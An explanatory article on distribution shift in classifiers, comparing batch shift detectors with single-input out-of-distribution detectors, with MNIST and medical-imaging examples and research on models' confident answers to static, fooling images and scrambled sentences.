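# Detecting distribution shift and recognising meaningless inputs to a classifier

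## What are distribution shift and meaningless input?

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Distribution shift and meaningless input can each make it go wrong even though the model itself has not changed. In a distribution shift, the data the classifier receives in use differ as a whole from its training data. A meaningless input is a single item, such as a picture of random static or a string of shuffled words, to which no class correctly applies. Both violate the assumption that every input a model receives in use comes from the same distribution as its training data, which *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls the closed-world assumption.

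The assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution often fails. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, single out two causes. The training data may have been collected in a skewed way, for example because students at the researcher's own university are easier to survey than prisoners. Or conditions may differ between the time or place where the data were collected and where the classifier is used.

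A classifier of handwritten digits makes a convenient example, because so much of the research uses one. The standard dataset, MNIST, holds 60,000 small greyscale pictures for training and 10,000 for testing, and the classes are the digits 0 to 9. Suppose that each digit made up a tenth of the training pictures, and that after installation one of four things happens:

- (a) many more 1s arrive than before;
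- (b) the camera slips out of focus and the digits arrive blurred;
- (c) people start to feed in letters;
- (d) a cable fails and the pictures turn to static.

### Why a classifier always has an answer

A neural-network classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. The scores can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so, as the textbook chapter *Softmax Regression* points out, they cannot serve as probabilities. The softmax function, which the chapter traces to the social scientist R. Duncan Luce in 1959, converts them. It takes the exponential of each score, which makes every value positive, and divides by the total, which makes the values sum to 1:

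probability of class i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₉))

where z₀ to z₉ are the scores for the ten digits. Take a picture with a score of 5 for "1", 3 for "7" and 0 for each of the other eight digits. Softmax turns these into 84% for "1", 11% for "7" and a little over half a percent for each of the rest. Now subtract 4 from every score, as if the evidence for all ten digits had weakened equally. The probabilities stay exactly where they were, because the subtraction cancels out of the fraction. Softmax keeps the comparison between the classes and throws away the information about how well any of them fits.

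The list also has no entry for "none of these". Its ten probabilities sum to 1, so the largest is at least 10%, and the classifier gives that class as its answer. The largest is usually far higher. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute this to the exponential, which grows so fast that a small addition to one score changes the output a lot. In the example above, adding one point to the score for "1" raises its probability from 84% to 93%. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random static into an MNIST classifier, the average top probability was 91%.

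It is reasonable to read a classifier's probability as a degree of certainty if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that about half of the inputs to which it gives a probability of 50% belong to the predicted class. But developers can only check calibration on inputs that have right answers, and good calibration on digits doesn't guarantee that the probabilities will be reliable on letters or static.

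### The kinds of shift

The training distribution p(x, y) is the probability of an input x occurring with its correct label y in the training data. The deployment distribution q(x, y) is the same probability for data seen in use. Distribution shift is any difference between the two, meaning p(x, y) ≠ q(x, y). Moreno-Torres and colleagues gave this definition under the name "dataset shift", after finding at least six other names for it in the literature. "Data shift" and "drift" are also common.

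Researchers sort shifts by the part of the joint distribution that changes. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting it up:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y)

Here p(x) is the distribution of inputs, p(y) is how common each class is, p(y | x) is how likely each label is for a given input, and p(x | y) is the distribution of inputs within a given class.

**Covariate shift** is a change in p(x) while p(y | x) stays the same. The blurred digits are an example, because a blurred 3 is still a 3. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a documentation page for a data-checking toolkit, gives the example of a vehicle detector trained mostly on clear daytime pictures and then used in heavy fog. The relation between picture and vehicle has not changed, but the detector had few training examples like the new pictures.

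**Label shift** is a change in p(y) while p(x | y) stays the same. For example, many more 1s might arrive, each looking like any 1 in the training data. This is harmless for clearly written digits, but it can change the best guess for an ambiguous one. If a 7 is three times as likely as a 1 to produce a certain scrawl, and both digits are equally common, "7" is the better guess, with a probability of 75%. If 1s rise to 55% of the stream and each other digit falls to 5%, 1s become eleven times as common as 7s, and the same scrawl is now a 1 with a probability of 79%. A classifier that still uses the old frequencies gets most such scrawls wrong.

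**Concept shift** is a change in p(y | x), which means that the right label for a given input changes. None of the four cases above involves it, but it can happen with digits. Many people in continental Europe write a 1 with a long upstroke, which a North American reader may take for a 7. If the classifier is moved from one continent to the other, the same picture can need a different label. In the pure form that Moreno-Torres and colleagues define, p(x) does not change, so inspecting the pictures alone could not reveal the problem.

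The chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* notes that a shift can be both covariate shift and label shift when every input has one definite label. For example, a large increase in neatly written 1s changes both p(y) and p(x) but leaves p(y | x) the same.

Researchers also disagree about whether the definitions should depend on causes. Moreno-Torres and colleagues allow covariate shift only where the input causes the label, as when a card user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and label shift only where the label causes the input, as when a disease produces symptoms. Someone who writes a digit has the digit in mind first, so the label causes the input there too. Under a strict reading of their definitions, blurred digits would count as concept shift, because p(x | y) has changed and p(y) has not. Later work on detection mostly drops the causal condition. *Out-of-Distribution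 Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes covariate shifts simply as label-preserving, which covers blur.

Real shifts may also combine several changes. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought it rarer for both factors to change together, and considered that case impossible to solve at the time. According to DataEval, however, real shifts often involve all three kinds together.

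The letters and the static fit this scheme badly. Letters bring in labels that had zero probability in training, which goes beyond a change in the proportions of known classes. Static has no y. It changes p(x) if enough of it arrives, but we can't write down a joint distribution of pictures and right labels for it without inventing a label for "nothing". The four cases compare as follows.

| What arrives | Does a right label exist? | Has the distribution changed? | Would a single input look odd? |
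|---|---|---|---|
| Many more 1s | Yes | Yes: label shift | No, each is an ordinary 1 |
| Blurred digits | Yes, while the digit stays legible | Yes: covariate shift | Yes, if the blur is strong |
| Letters | Yes, but it is not on the list | Yes, if they keep arriving: new classes | Often, though an O passes for a 0 |
| Static | No | Yes, if it keeps arriving: none of the three kinds | Yes |

Extra 1s in a set of digit images change the distribution, even though each image is a normal digit. Conversely, a single image of static among a year's worth of digits is obviously wrong but barely changes the distribution. Researchers therefore test for shift on batches of inputs and decide whether to reject each input individually.

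### Three things called "out-of-distribution"

Much of the confusion in this field comes from the term "out-of-distribution", or OOD. Some papers apply it to a whole dataset. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), for example, calls test data out-of-distribution whenever their joint distribution differs from that of the training data, so the stream with too many 1s would qualify. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) lists covariate shift and label shift separately and uses the term only for samples from classes that the model does not have. "OOD detection" usually means deciding whether a single input comes from somewhere other than the training distribution.

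Even for one input the term covers three different situations.

The blurred 3 is an altered input of a known class. Its correct label is one of the classifier's options, so the best outcome is for the classifier to give that label. Yang and colleagues observe that researchers mostly use covariate shift to test how accurately a model classifies the altered inputs, and less often to test whether it detects the shift.

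An unseen-class input is a meaningful input whose true class is missing from the classifier's list, such as a letter given to the digit classifier. Li and colleagues give the example of an aeroplane shown to a model that can only tell cats from dogs. Every available answer is wrong, so the model should decline to answer. The input is still worth keeping because it can be used for later training. Yang and colleagues describe a branch of research, novelty detection, that collects such inputs for this purpose. For example, someone could extend the digit classifier to read letters.

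The picture of static is a meaningless input. Every label the classifier can choose is wrong here too, but adding labels for letters or other symbols would not help, because the picture shows nothing to recognise.

The usual terms for distribution shift don't cover meaningless input such as static. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) proposes two independent axes: semantic shift, when new categories appear, and covariate shift, when the categories stay the same but other features change. An input can show either shift or both, as a blurred letter does for a classifier trained on sharp digits. Static has no position on the semantic axis because it belongs to no category, old or new. Even so, benchmarks have long grouped it with other shifted inputs. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and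 Srikant (2017) tested their detector on photographs of unfamiliar objects and scenes and on two sets of 10,000 images of pure noise, and classed them all as out-of-distribution data.

This matters because different inputs call for different responses. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann et al., 2026) argues that some foreign inputs are corrupt or irrelevant and should be discarded, while others are an opportunity to extend the model. It also argues that users cannot distinguish the two from a single "oddness" score.

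However, the boundaries between the three are vague. As a camera goes further out of focus, a 3 gradually becomes a grey smudge with no right label, and no particular amount of blur marks the point where it stops being a digit. The boundaries also depend on the classifier's purpose, since static would be a valid class for one that diagnoses faulty cameras.

### How researchers measure detection

Detecting a shift usually means running a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. The test assumes that they do (p = q). The **p-value** is the probability, under that assumption, of a difference at least as large as the one observed. For example, if a tenth of all digits are 1s, only about one in 500 batches of 100 digits will contain twenty or more 1s, so a batch with twenty has a p-value of about 0.002. This example treats the share of 1s in the training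 distribution as known, whereas a two-sample test has to estimate it from data. The tester sets a limit in advance and reports a shift when the p-value falls below it. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), an experimental comparison of shift detectors, used the customary limit of 0.05.

The **false alarm rate** is how often a test raises an alarm when there is no difference, and **power** is how often it detects a difference that exists. Suppose a test raises an alarm when a batch of 100 contains sixteen or more 1s. With nothing wrong, that happens in about 4% of batches. If the share of 1s has doubled to 20%, it happens in about 87%. A stricter rule would lower both figures, so improving one without worsening the other requires a larger batch.

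A detector that judges single inputs gives each one a score, and someone must then choose a threshold for calling an input foreign. The **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates such a detector without requiring that choice. It is the chance that the detector scores a random foreign input as more foreign than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured it for their MNIST classifier with the simplest possible score, a low top softmax probability. The AUROC was 0.96 for handwritten characters that are not digits, but only 0.85 for letters in printed typefaces. For static, it was 0.99 when each pixel's brightness was equally likely to take any value and 0.90 when brightness followed a bell curve. Although the bell-curve static drew an average top probability of 91%, the detector could still distinguish it from digits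 most of the time, because real digits tended to get even higher top probabilities.

**FPR@95** (the false positive rate at 95% acceptance) is the share of foreign inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary inputs. Lower is better. AUROC and FPR@95 can give quite different impressions of the same detector. Liang and colleagues tested a classifier of small colour photographs in ten classes on photographs from another collection. The top-probability score reached an AUROC of 0.953, but its FPR@95 was 34.7%, so it accepted about a third of the foreign photographs.

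Neither measure accounts for how rare foreign inputs are. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that the AUROC is not ideal when one group far outnumbers the other. If that last detector is given 100,000 pictures, of which 100 are foreign, it rejects about 65 of the foreign ones and wrongly rejects roughly 5,000 ordinary ones.

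## How does detecting a shift differ from judging a single input?

Both tasks are hypothesis tests, and Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024), in *Combine and Conquer*, present them side by side in that form. For a shift detector, the null hypothesis (the assumption that the test tries to reject) is that nothing has changed:

H₀: p = q

The detector takes reference data from p and a window of m new inputs. Dadalto and colleagues assume that the correct labels for these inputs are not yet available and that the model stays fixed in the meantime.

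A single-input detector compares the score s(x) of one input x with a threshold. Its null hypothesis is that this single input came from p.

| | Shift detector | Single-input detector |
|---|---|---|
| Takes in | A window of m inputs and reference data | One input |
| Reports | Whether p and q differ | Whether to reject this input |
| False alarm | An alarm although nothing has changed | Rejection of an ordinary input |
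| Miss | A changed stream passes as unchanged | A foreign input gets a class |
| Possible response | Investigate, recalibrate or retrain | Withhold the answer or ask a person |

A false alarm rate of 5% applies to windows for a shift detector and to individual inputs for a single-input detector. Suppose 20,000 ordinary inputs arrive and a shift detector examines them in 100 windows of 200. At a rate of 5%, it raises about five false alarms, each of which somebody has to investigate. A single-input detector with the same rate rejects about 1,000 of the inputs.

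If a detector misses a persistent shift in one window, it can still catch it in a later one. Even a detector with a power of 50% misses the shift in five separate windows in a row only about 3% of the time. When a single-input detector misses a foreign input, the classifier immediately gives that input a wrong answer. But a shift detector can't report anything until its window is full, and by then the classifier has usually answered the inputs in it.

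The two results also justify different actions. An alarm about a window doesn't identify any input as faulty, so it gives no reason to reject any particular input. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) describes what a manufacturer in the European Union could do instead. The manufacturer would regularly compare images arriving from clinics with those used to validate the product. After an alarm, it would look for a cause, such as new equipment or a different mix of patients, and reassess the risks. It would correct the product only if the shift turned out to matter.

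The right correction for a shift depends on its cause. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that developers can often deal with a change in how common a disease is by recalibrating the classifier's outputs. If the cause is a new scanner, the same correction may make the probabilities much worse. Rejecting a single input doesn't require identifying a cause, because the model stays as it is.

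### A stream with a foreign source

A simple formula helps to show when each detector works. Dadalto and colleagues write the deployment distribution as a mixture:

q = (1 − b)p + bv

Here v is the distribution of inputs from a foreign source, and b is the share of the stream that comes from it, from 0 when nothing has changed to 1 when every input comes from v. Dadalto and colleagues define the mixture for inputs and labels together, but a mixture of inputs alone also covers static, which has no label. For example, if a loose cable turns one picture in a hundred to static, v is the distribution of static pictures and b is 0.01.

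However, "foreign" does not have to mean odd. If the source v produces only inputs that were already common in p, b can be large without any odd inputs in the stream.

### First example: more elderly patients

Suppose half of the patients in a classifier's training data were elderly. After deployment, the share rises to 70%, while the patients within each age group look the same as before. In the formula, v is the distribution of elderly patients and b is 0.4. The training mix makes up 60% of the stream, and half of those patients are elderly, which accounts for 30% of the stream. The additional source is entirely elderly and accounts for the other 40%.

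No individual patient is unusual. An elderly patient is 1.4 times as likely under the new mix as under the old one (0.7 against 0.5), and no patient gives stronger evidence of the change. Any single-input detector with a 5% false alarm rate can therefore do no better than flag one elderly patient in ten, which is 5% of all patients before the shift and 7% after it.

A window of 200 patients, by contrast, contains 140 elderly patients on average, where the old mix would give 100. The standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in such a count, is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1. A count of 140 is therefore about 5.7 standard errors above 100, a gap that chance would produce in fewer than one in ten million windows under the old mix.

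The window reveals the shift because it combines weak evidence from many patients. Each elderly patient multiplies the odds in favour of the new mix by 1.4 (0.7/0.5), and each younger patient multiplies them by 0.6 (0.3/0.5). For 140 elderly and 60 younger patients, the combined factor is about 14 million to one in favour of the new mix. With only 20 patients, the expected number of elderly patients would be 14 under the new mix and 10 under the old, a difference of 1.8 standard errors, which is below the usual threshold.

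### Second example: a little static

Now suppose that 1% of the pictures sent to the digit classifier are static, and that a single-input detector catches all of them with a false alarm rate of 5%. In a sample of 200 pictures, the detector rejects on average the two pictures of static and about ten of the 198 ordinary digits. That makes about 12 rejections, compared with the 10 expected without static. The standard error is about 3, so no test on the number of rejections would reliably detect the difference.

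Among 20,000 pictures, the detector rejects all 200 pictures of static and about 990 ordinary digits. The total of 1,190 is about 6 standard errors above the expected 1,000, so the fault is now obvious. But only about one in six rejected pictures is static, and the rest are ordinary digits.

These figures depend heavily on the false alarm rate. Static may be so unlike digits that the detector could still catch all of it with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. A window of 200 would then contain about 2.2 rejections instead of the 0.2 expected without static, so even two would be suspicious. But a general-purpose shift test compares whole sets of pictures, not just the few strange ones. DataEval therefore warns that a batch can pass a drift test and still contain a handful of real anomalies.

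The same arithmetic explains why counting rejections may not reveal the elderly patients. If a detector rejects a share a of ordinary inputs and a share t of inputs from v, the overall share of rejections rises by b(t − a). For static, t is 1 and the rise is 0.95 percentage points, which becomes visible in a large enough window. If the detector rejects elderly patients as often as patients in general, t equals a and the rise is zero, however many patients arrive.

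### The evidence from subgroup shifts

Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested this kind of change on images. They call it a subgroup shift, in which groups already present in the reference data become more or less common. In an extended study, *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images*, Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2023) formally defined it as a shift in which every input that can occur in deployment could also occur in the reference data, but the two distributions differ.

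The 2022 experiment used MNIST and ODIN, Liang and colleagues' single-input detector, which scores an input by an adjusted version of the classifier's top probability. In one condition, the classifier was trained on every digit except 5 and then received 5s. In the other, it was trained on all ten digits, and the stream changed from a mixture of digits to only 5s. Both classifiers were 98% accurate on the digits they were trained on.

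| What the classifier had learned | What the 5s are | AUROC | Share of 5s rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All digits except 5 | An unseen class | 0.96 | 80% |
| All ten digits | A known class that has become more common | 0.44 | 4% |

Koch and colleagues set the threshold so that ODIN accepted 95% of ordinary digits. In the second condition, it rejected 5s slightly less often than digits in general, even though the stream had changed about as much as a stream of digits can. The images of 5s came from the same collection in both conditions, but the results differed because 5s belonged to the training distribution in only one of them.

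The classifier could read 5s, so there was no reason to reject them, and it would be odd to call the 4% a malfunction. Koch and colleagues describe the result as a fundamental limitation of single-input detection, which is slightly too strong, strictly speaking. If a tenth of ordinary digits are 5s, a rule that rejects every second 5 has a false alarm rate of 5% and catches half of the new stream. But choosing that rule would require knowing in advance which digit would become more common, and the rule would reject pictures that the classifier reads correctly.

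To detect shifts in a window of inputs, the 2022 study tried two tests. The first, a deep kernel test, learns features that differ between the old and new images and compares their averages. The second, taken from Rabanser and colleagues, compares the classifier's output probabilities on the two sets. To create shifts, the researchers made 5s up to 100 times as common relative to other digits, and did the same with one hospital's images in Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node biopsies from five hospitals. They reported that the deep kernel test detected such shifts reliably.

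This early result came from one toy dataset and one medical dataset. The follow-up studies add evidence that subgroup shifts matter and that tests on windows can find them. They rely on the 2022 experiment for the comparison with single-input detectors instead of repeating it.

In the 2023 study, Koch and colleagues covered parts of half the MNIST digits with rectangles and trained a classifier on the mixture. It was 98.6% accurate on intact digits and 91.9% on covered ones. If only covered digits arrive, accuracy falls from an overall 95.2% to 91.9%, even though the classifier was trained on thousands of similar pictures. The deep kernel test detected this shift reliably with 100 pictures. A classifier-based test, which trains a second classifier to tell old pictures from new ones, needed fewer. The test on output probabilities still had low power with 500.

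The differences in Camelyon17 were larger. A tumour classifier trained on data from all five hospitals was 86.0% accurate overall, but its accuracy at individual hospitals ranged from 75.9% to 92.6%. Moving from the mixed data to the hospital with the lowest accuracy would lower its accuracy by ten percentage points without introducing any unfamiliar kind of image. The classifier-based test detected the move to a single hospital very reliably.

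The 2024 study by Koch and colleagues used 130,486 retinal photographs and a classifier that graded diabetic retinopathy, which is eye damage caused by diabetes. The classifier found between 50% and 79% of the cases that needed referral, depending on the patient's ethnic group. The classifier-based test always detected a shift towards lower-quality images or patients with other eye diseases when it had 500 training images and windows of 500 images.

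A shift to female patients only was much harder to detect. The classifier-based test needed 30,000 training images to detect it 79% of the time, and with 1,000 it raised an alarm about as often as it would have without any shift. The test has to train on images from deployment as well as on reference images, so a clinic could collect thousands of photographs before the change became detectable.

By contrast, detecting a shift to photographs too poor for a doctor to interpret took only 100 training images and a window of about 50. The reference data included no such photographs.

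The results for ethnic groups suggest that subgroup shifts and foreign inputs lie on a continuum. About 69% of the training images came from Latin American patients, so if the stream changes to Latin American patients only, each of them is just 1.4 times as likely as before. Asian patients made up about 6%, so in a stream of Asian patients only, each is about 18 times as likely. The classifier-based test needed 2,000 training images to detect the first change almost perfectly, and 500 were enough for the second. Koch and colleagues suggest that a shift towards a rare group resembles the arrival of out-of-distribution data. The formal definition hides this resemblance because it doesn't distinguish inputs that were extremely rare in the reference data from those that were common.

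### Later work in medical imaging

A test on windows can miss subgroup shifts too. Roschewitz and colleagues changed the proportion of women in sets of chest X-rays and found that a test on the classifier's outputs detected fewer than 5% of these shifts. The classifier was trained to find pneumonia, and changing the proportion of women may barely alter its outputs. On mammograms from 250 examinations, the same test detected 25% of the changes in the mix of scanners. Tests on image features detected at least 80%, except when the features came from an untrained network. Pooling many inputs therefore helps only if the quantity the test compares differs between the groups.

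If hospitals recorded every relevant attribute, they could count patients, as in the example of the elderly. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) examined how much such records miss. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise enlarged hearts, using a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. An algorithm then sorted the test images into 15 groups, using the classifier's predictions and features from a second model. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across these groups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded attributes such as age, sex and the angle of the X-ray.

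The wider range of accuracy is partly a product of the method. The three least accurate groups were all characterised by positive predictions, so the algorithm had partly grouped the classifier's false alarms together. Without those three, the lowest accuracy is 83%, and the range is no wider than for the recorded attributes. The differences in sensitivity, the share of enlarged hearts that the classifier found, are harder to explain this way. Sensitivity was 15% in one group that the recorded attributes only partly explained, compared with a low of 39% among the recorded groups. If such a group became more common, the classifier would miss more disease, and a count of recorded attributes might not reveal the change.

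Other recent work tests directly whether performance has fallen within a subgroup. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) proposes tests, mainly for tabular data, that identify the subgroups in which a model has become worse. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes a test that uses the inputs and whether each prediction was correct, and can reveal a local decline while overall performance stays stable. Both approaches need correct labels for at least some of the new inputs, while an ordinary shift detector doesn't need any. The second paper lists gradual decline within a patient subgroup as an open problem when data are limited.

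### When one detector fires and the other does not

A system can run both kinds of detector, and the combination of results is more informative than either alone.

If the cable to the digit classifier fails completely, the single-input detector rejects nearly every picture, and the shift detector raises an alarm as soon as a window is full. The operator should repair the cable, and retraining the classifier would be pointless. Heavy blur can also set off both detectors, but retraining on blurred digits may help in that case because the pictures still have correct labels.

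Only the shift detector fires when many more 1s arrive, when elderly patients become more common, or when a tumour classifier is moved to one of the hospitals in its training data. Each input is still of a familiar kind, so the system should not reject it. The system can keep answering while somebody checks its accuracy on the group that has grown.

When static is rare, such as two pictures in a window of 200, usually only the single-input detector fires. The system should reject those pictures and leave the model unchanged. But a few rejections are weak evidence of any fault, because a detector with a 5% false alarm rate rejects about ten of every 200 ordinary digits.

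Both a shift test and a single-input detector can miss a problem. A few letter Os given to a digit classifier can pass for zeros, and a shift test with too little training data can miss a change in the sex ratio of retinal patients. Neither method can detect pure concept shift, however large the window, because the inputs don't change. Finding it requires new labels to compare with the classifier's predictions.

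## What do trained models do with inputs that mean nothing?

Hendrycks and Gimpel's MNIST classifier gave confident answers to random noise that nobody had designed to mislead it. Other researchers have deliberately made meaningless inputs from pictures and sentences. They recorded the models' answers and the probability the models assigned to each, and some tried to train the models to refuse to answer.

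### Pictures that nobody can recognise

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2015) used an evolutionary search to find meaningless pictures that a classifier would confidently assign to a class. The search started with random pictures, changed them at random and kept the versions that raised the classifier's probability for some class. For each of the ten digits in MNIST, it found pictures that still looked like static but to which the classifier gave a 99.99% probability of being that digit.

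The search was less successful with a network that sorted photographs into a thousand classes. Pictures evolved pixel by pixel reached a median probability of about 22%. A second method, which favours symmetry and repetition, reached a median of 88%. Its pictures look like abstract patterns, though some share a feature with the class, such as yellow and black stripes for a school bus.

Nguyen and colleagues then retrained the classifiers with the fooling pictures as an additional class. The photograph classifier became much harder to fool, and its median confidence in newly evolved patterns fell to about 12%. Retraining didn't protect the MNIST classifier. However often they repeated it, a new search found more static that the classifier labelled as digits with very high probability.

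A search like this proves that such pictures exist. It can't show how often a broken camera would produce one.

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) removed pixels from real photographs. They worked partly with CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, where they blanked out the pixels that mattered least to the classifier's prediction until only 5% were left, about 51 of the 1,024 in each photograph. The classifier still gave confident predictions, but people could no longer tell what the photographs showed.

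They then trained new classifiers on only these remnants. The new classifiers were nearly as accurate on the remnants of test photographs as ordinary classifiers are on whole photographs. So the 51 pixels carry information about the class, even in photographs the classifier has never seen. An input can therefore mean nothing to a person and still be good statistical evidence for a label.

### Why confidence can grow with distance

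Goodfellow and colleagues called noise that draws a confident prediction "rubbish examples". According to *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018), they suspected that the surprisingly linear behaviour of neural networks was the cause. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) formalised this idea as a theorem in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*.

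A ReLU network alternates weighted sums with a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For any picture, some units output zero and the rest pass on their sums. As long as the same units output zero, the network computes one linear formula for each class, a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. Only finitely many patterns of zeros are possible, so the network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, each with its own formulas.

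Now take an input x and multiply all its values by a growing number α. This moves the input away in a straight line. The line can cross only a finite number of borders, so beyond some distance it stays in one region for good. From there on, the score for class i is

zᵢ = α(wᵢ · x) + bᵢ

where wᵢ and bᵢ are the weights and the constant for class i in that last region. The difference between the scores of two classes is then

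zᵢ − zⱼ = α(wᵢ − wⱼ) · x + (bᵢ − bⱼ)

The first term grows in proportion to α and the second is fixed, so the gap between the two classes grows without limit unless they have exactly the same slope in this direction.

Softmax converts the gap into a probability. With two classes and a gap of g, the leading class gets 1 / (1 + exp(−g)):

| Gap between the two scores | Probability of the leading class |
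|---|---|
| 1 | 73% |
| 5 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

Suppose the constants are equal and the gap between the two scores is 1 at some point in the last region. Ten times as far out, the gap is 10, and the probability of the leading class has risen from 73% to almost 100%, even though the input is no closer to the training data. The same happens with more classes, because the gap between the leading class's score and every other score also grows.

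Rescaling the scores doesn't help. If a developer divides them all by 3, the gap still grows without limit, and an input only has to be three times as far away to produce the same gap. Hein and colleagues instead proposed training the network to assign equal probability to every class on noise and on the nearby points where it is most confident. This can lower its confidence on noise similar to the training noise. But the retrained network is still a ReLU network, so the theorem still applies far enough out.

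The theorem proves less about real pictures, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so a picture can't be scaled up indefinitely. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, two MNIST-sized pictures can be at most 28 units apart (the square root of 784 pixels), for example when one is all black and the other all white. Static falls within the same pixel range as the digits. Whether the gap becomes large within that range depends on the particular network and has to be measured. The theorem does show that nothing in the design of a ReLU network makes it less confident as inputs become stranger.

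This form of the argument doesn't apply to text, because a sentence can't be multiplied by a number. The evidence for language models comes from experiments.

### Questions cut down to one word

Feng and colleagues shortened texts much as Carter and colleagues later removed pixels from photographs. Feng's method, input reduction, repeatedly deletes the least important word from an input for as long as the model's prediction stays the same. It estimates a word's importance from the model's gradient, which approximates how far the probability of the prediction would fall without that word.

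One example comes from a reading test in which a model has to find the answer to a question in a paragraph. The paragraph says that John Jacob Astor gave Nikola Tesla money for a lighting system and that Tesla spent it on experiments in Colorado Springs. The question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" Input reduction cut the question to the single word "did". The model still gave the Colorado Springs experiments as its answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

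Questions in the reading test and questions about pictures both shrank to an average of 2.3 words. The third task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) entails a second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. The hypotheses shrank to 1.5 words on average.

Deletion stopped as soon as a prediction would have changed, so the models' predictions stayed the same by design. The informative result is that the texts became very short while the models' confidence fell only slightly or, for the picture questions, rose. People did much worse when given the shortened texts. Their score on the reading test fell from 81 to 32, and their accuracy on the picture questions fell from 76% to 41%.

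On the inference task, human accuracy fell from 76% to 28% when the right answer was "entails", but hardly changed, from 55% to 53%, when it was "neither". The small change makes sense because a stray word neither follows from the premise nor contradicts it, so it isn't clear that the model's answer was wrong in those cases.

Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to be unsure about the remnants. They did this with entropy, H, a measure that is highest when a model spreads its probability evenly over all the answers. Ordinary training maximises the log-probability of the right answer y for each input x. They added the entropy on the reduced inputs x̃:

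Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(y | x̃))

Here f is the model's probability, and λ is the weight on the second sum. Accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed. Afterwards, the reading questions could be cut only to 5.0 words instead of 2.3, so the remaining words were more likely to make sense. For the other two tasks, the remaining text grew by less than one word.

### Nine ways to ruin a sentence

Input reduction searches for the part of an input that leaves the prediction unchanged. In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) instead applied fixed procedures, most of which aren't designed to produce a particular outcome. They call such a procedure a destructive transformation. If f is the function that gives an input its correct label, the transformation turns x into an x′ for which f(x′) is undefined, so no label applies.

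Their main model was RoBERTa, a relative of the language model BERT with about 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it separately on five datasets covering three tasks: deciding whether two sentences paraphrase each other, deciding whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative opinion, and natural language inference. When a task used two sentences, they ruined only one of the two.

In one example from MNLI, a large inference dataset, the premise is a recommendation to make some crucial distinctions when reviewing a certain history, and the hypothesis is a paraphrase of it. RoBERTa classified the pair as entailment with a probability of 0.99. Gupta and colleagues then sorted the words of the hypothesis alphabetically, so that it began "back certain distinctions imperative in is looking". RoBERTa still classified the pair as entailment, with a probability of 0.97.

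Four of the nine transformations reorder whole sets of words. Another four use gradients, as Feng and colleagues did, to find the less important half of the words or the single most important one. For the ninth, Gupta and colleagues trained a phrase-based translation program on sentence pairs that all had the same label. It produced ungrammatical text full of phrases typical of that label.

To check that the transformed sentences were meaningless, they showed crowd workers 100 sentences from each transformation. Three workers judged each sentence, and the majority decided. The workers also called 8% of the untouched sentences meaningless, which roughly indicates the error in these judgments. The last two columns of the table give RoBERTa's results on MNLI.

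| Transformation | Judged meaningless | Same prediction as before | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the words alphabetically | 94% | 79.1% | 94.9% |
| Reverse the word order | 96% | 76.9% | 94.2% |
| Shuffle until no two neighbours stay together | 94% | 79.4% | 94.9% |
| Use the premise, sorted, as the hypothesis | 95% | 90.5%* | 98.0% |
| Replace the less important half with random words | 91% | 63.0% | 94.8% |
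| Replace the less important half with an important word | 100% | 49.7% | 90.5% |
| Drop the less important half | 86% | 69.4% | 94.0% |
| Use one word of the premise as the hypothesis | 100% | 80.4%* | 94.9% |
| Generate text typical of one label | 80% | 57.0% | 95.1% |

*This is the share of pairs classified as entailment. The new hypothesis here is unrelated to the old one, so a comparison with the original prediction would be pointless.

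If the predictions for ruined pairs were unrelated to the original ones, the two would agree in about 33.3% of cases. Every figure in the table is well above that.

The average confidence across all nine transformations was 94.63%, compared with 98.27% on intact pairs. Confidence hardly depends on how much damage a transformation does. When a repeated word filled half of the hypothesis, RoBERTa changed its answer about half the time, but its average confidence was still 90%, so it was usually confident in the new answer too.

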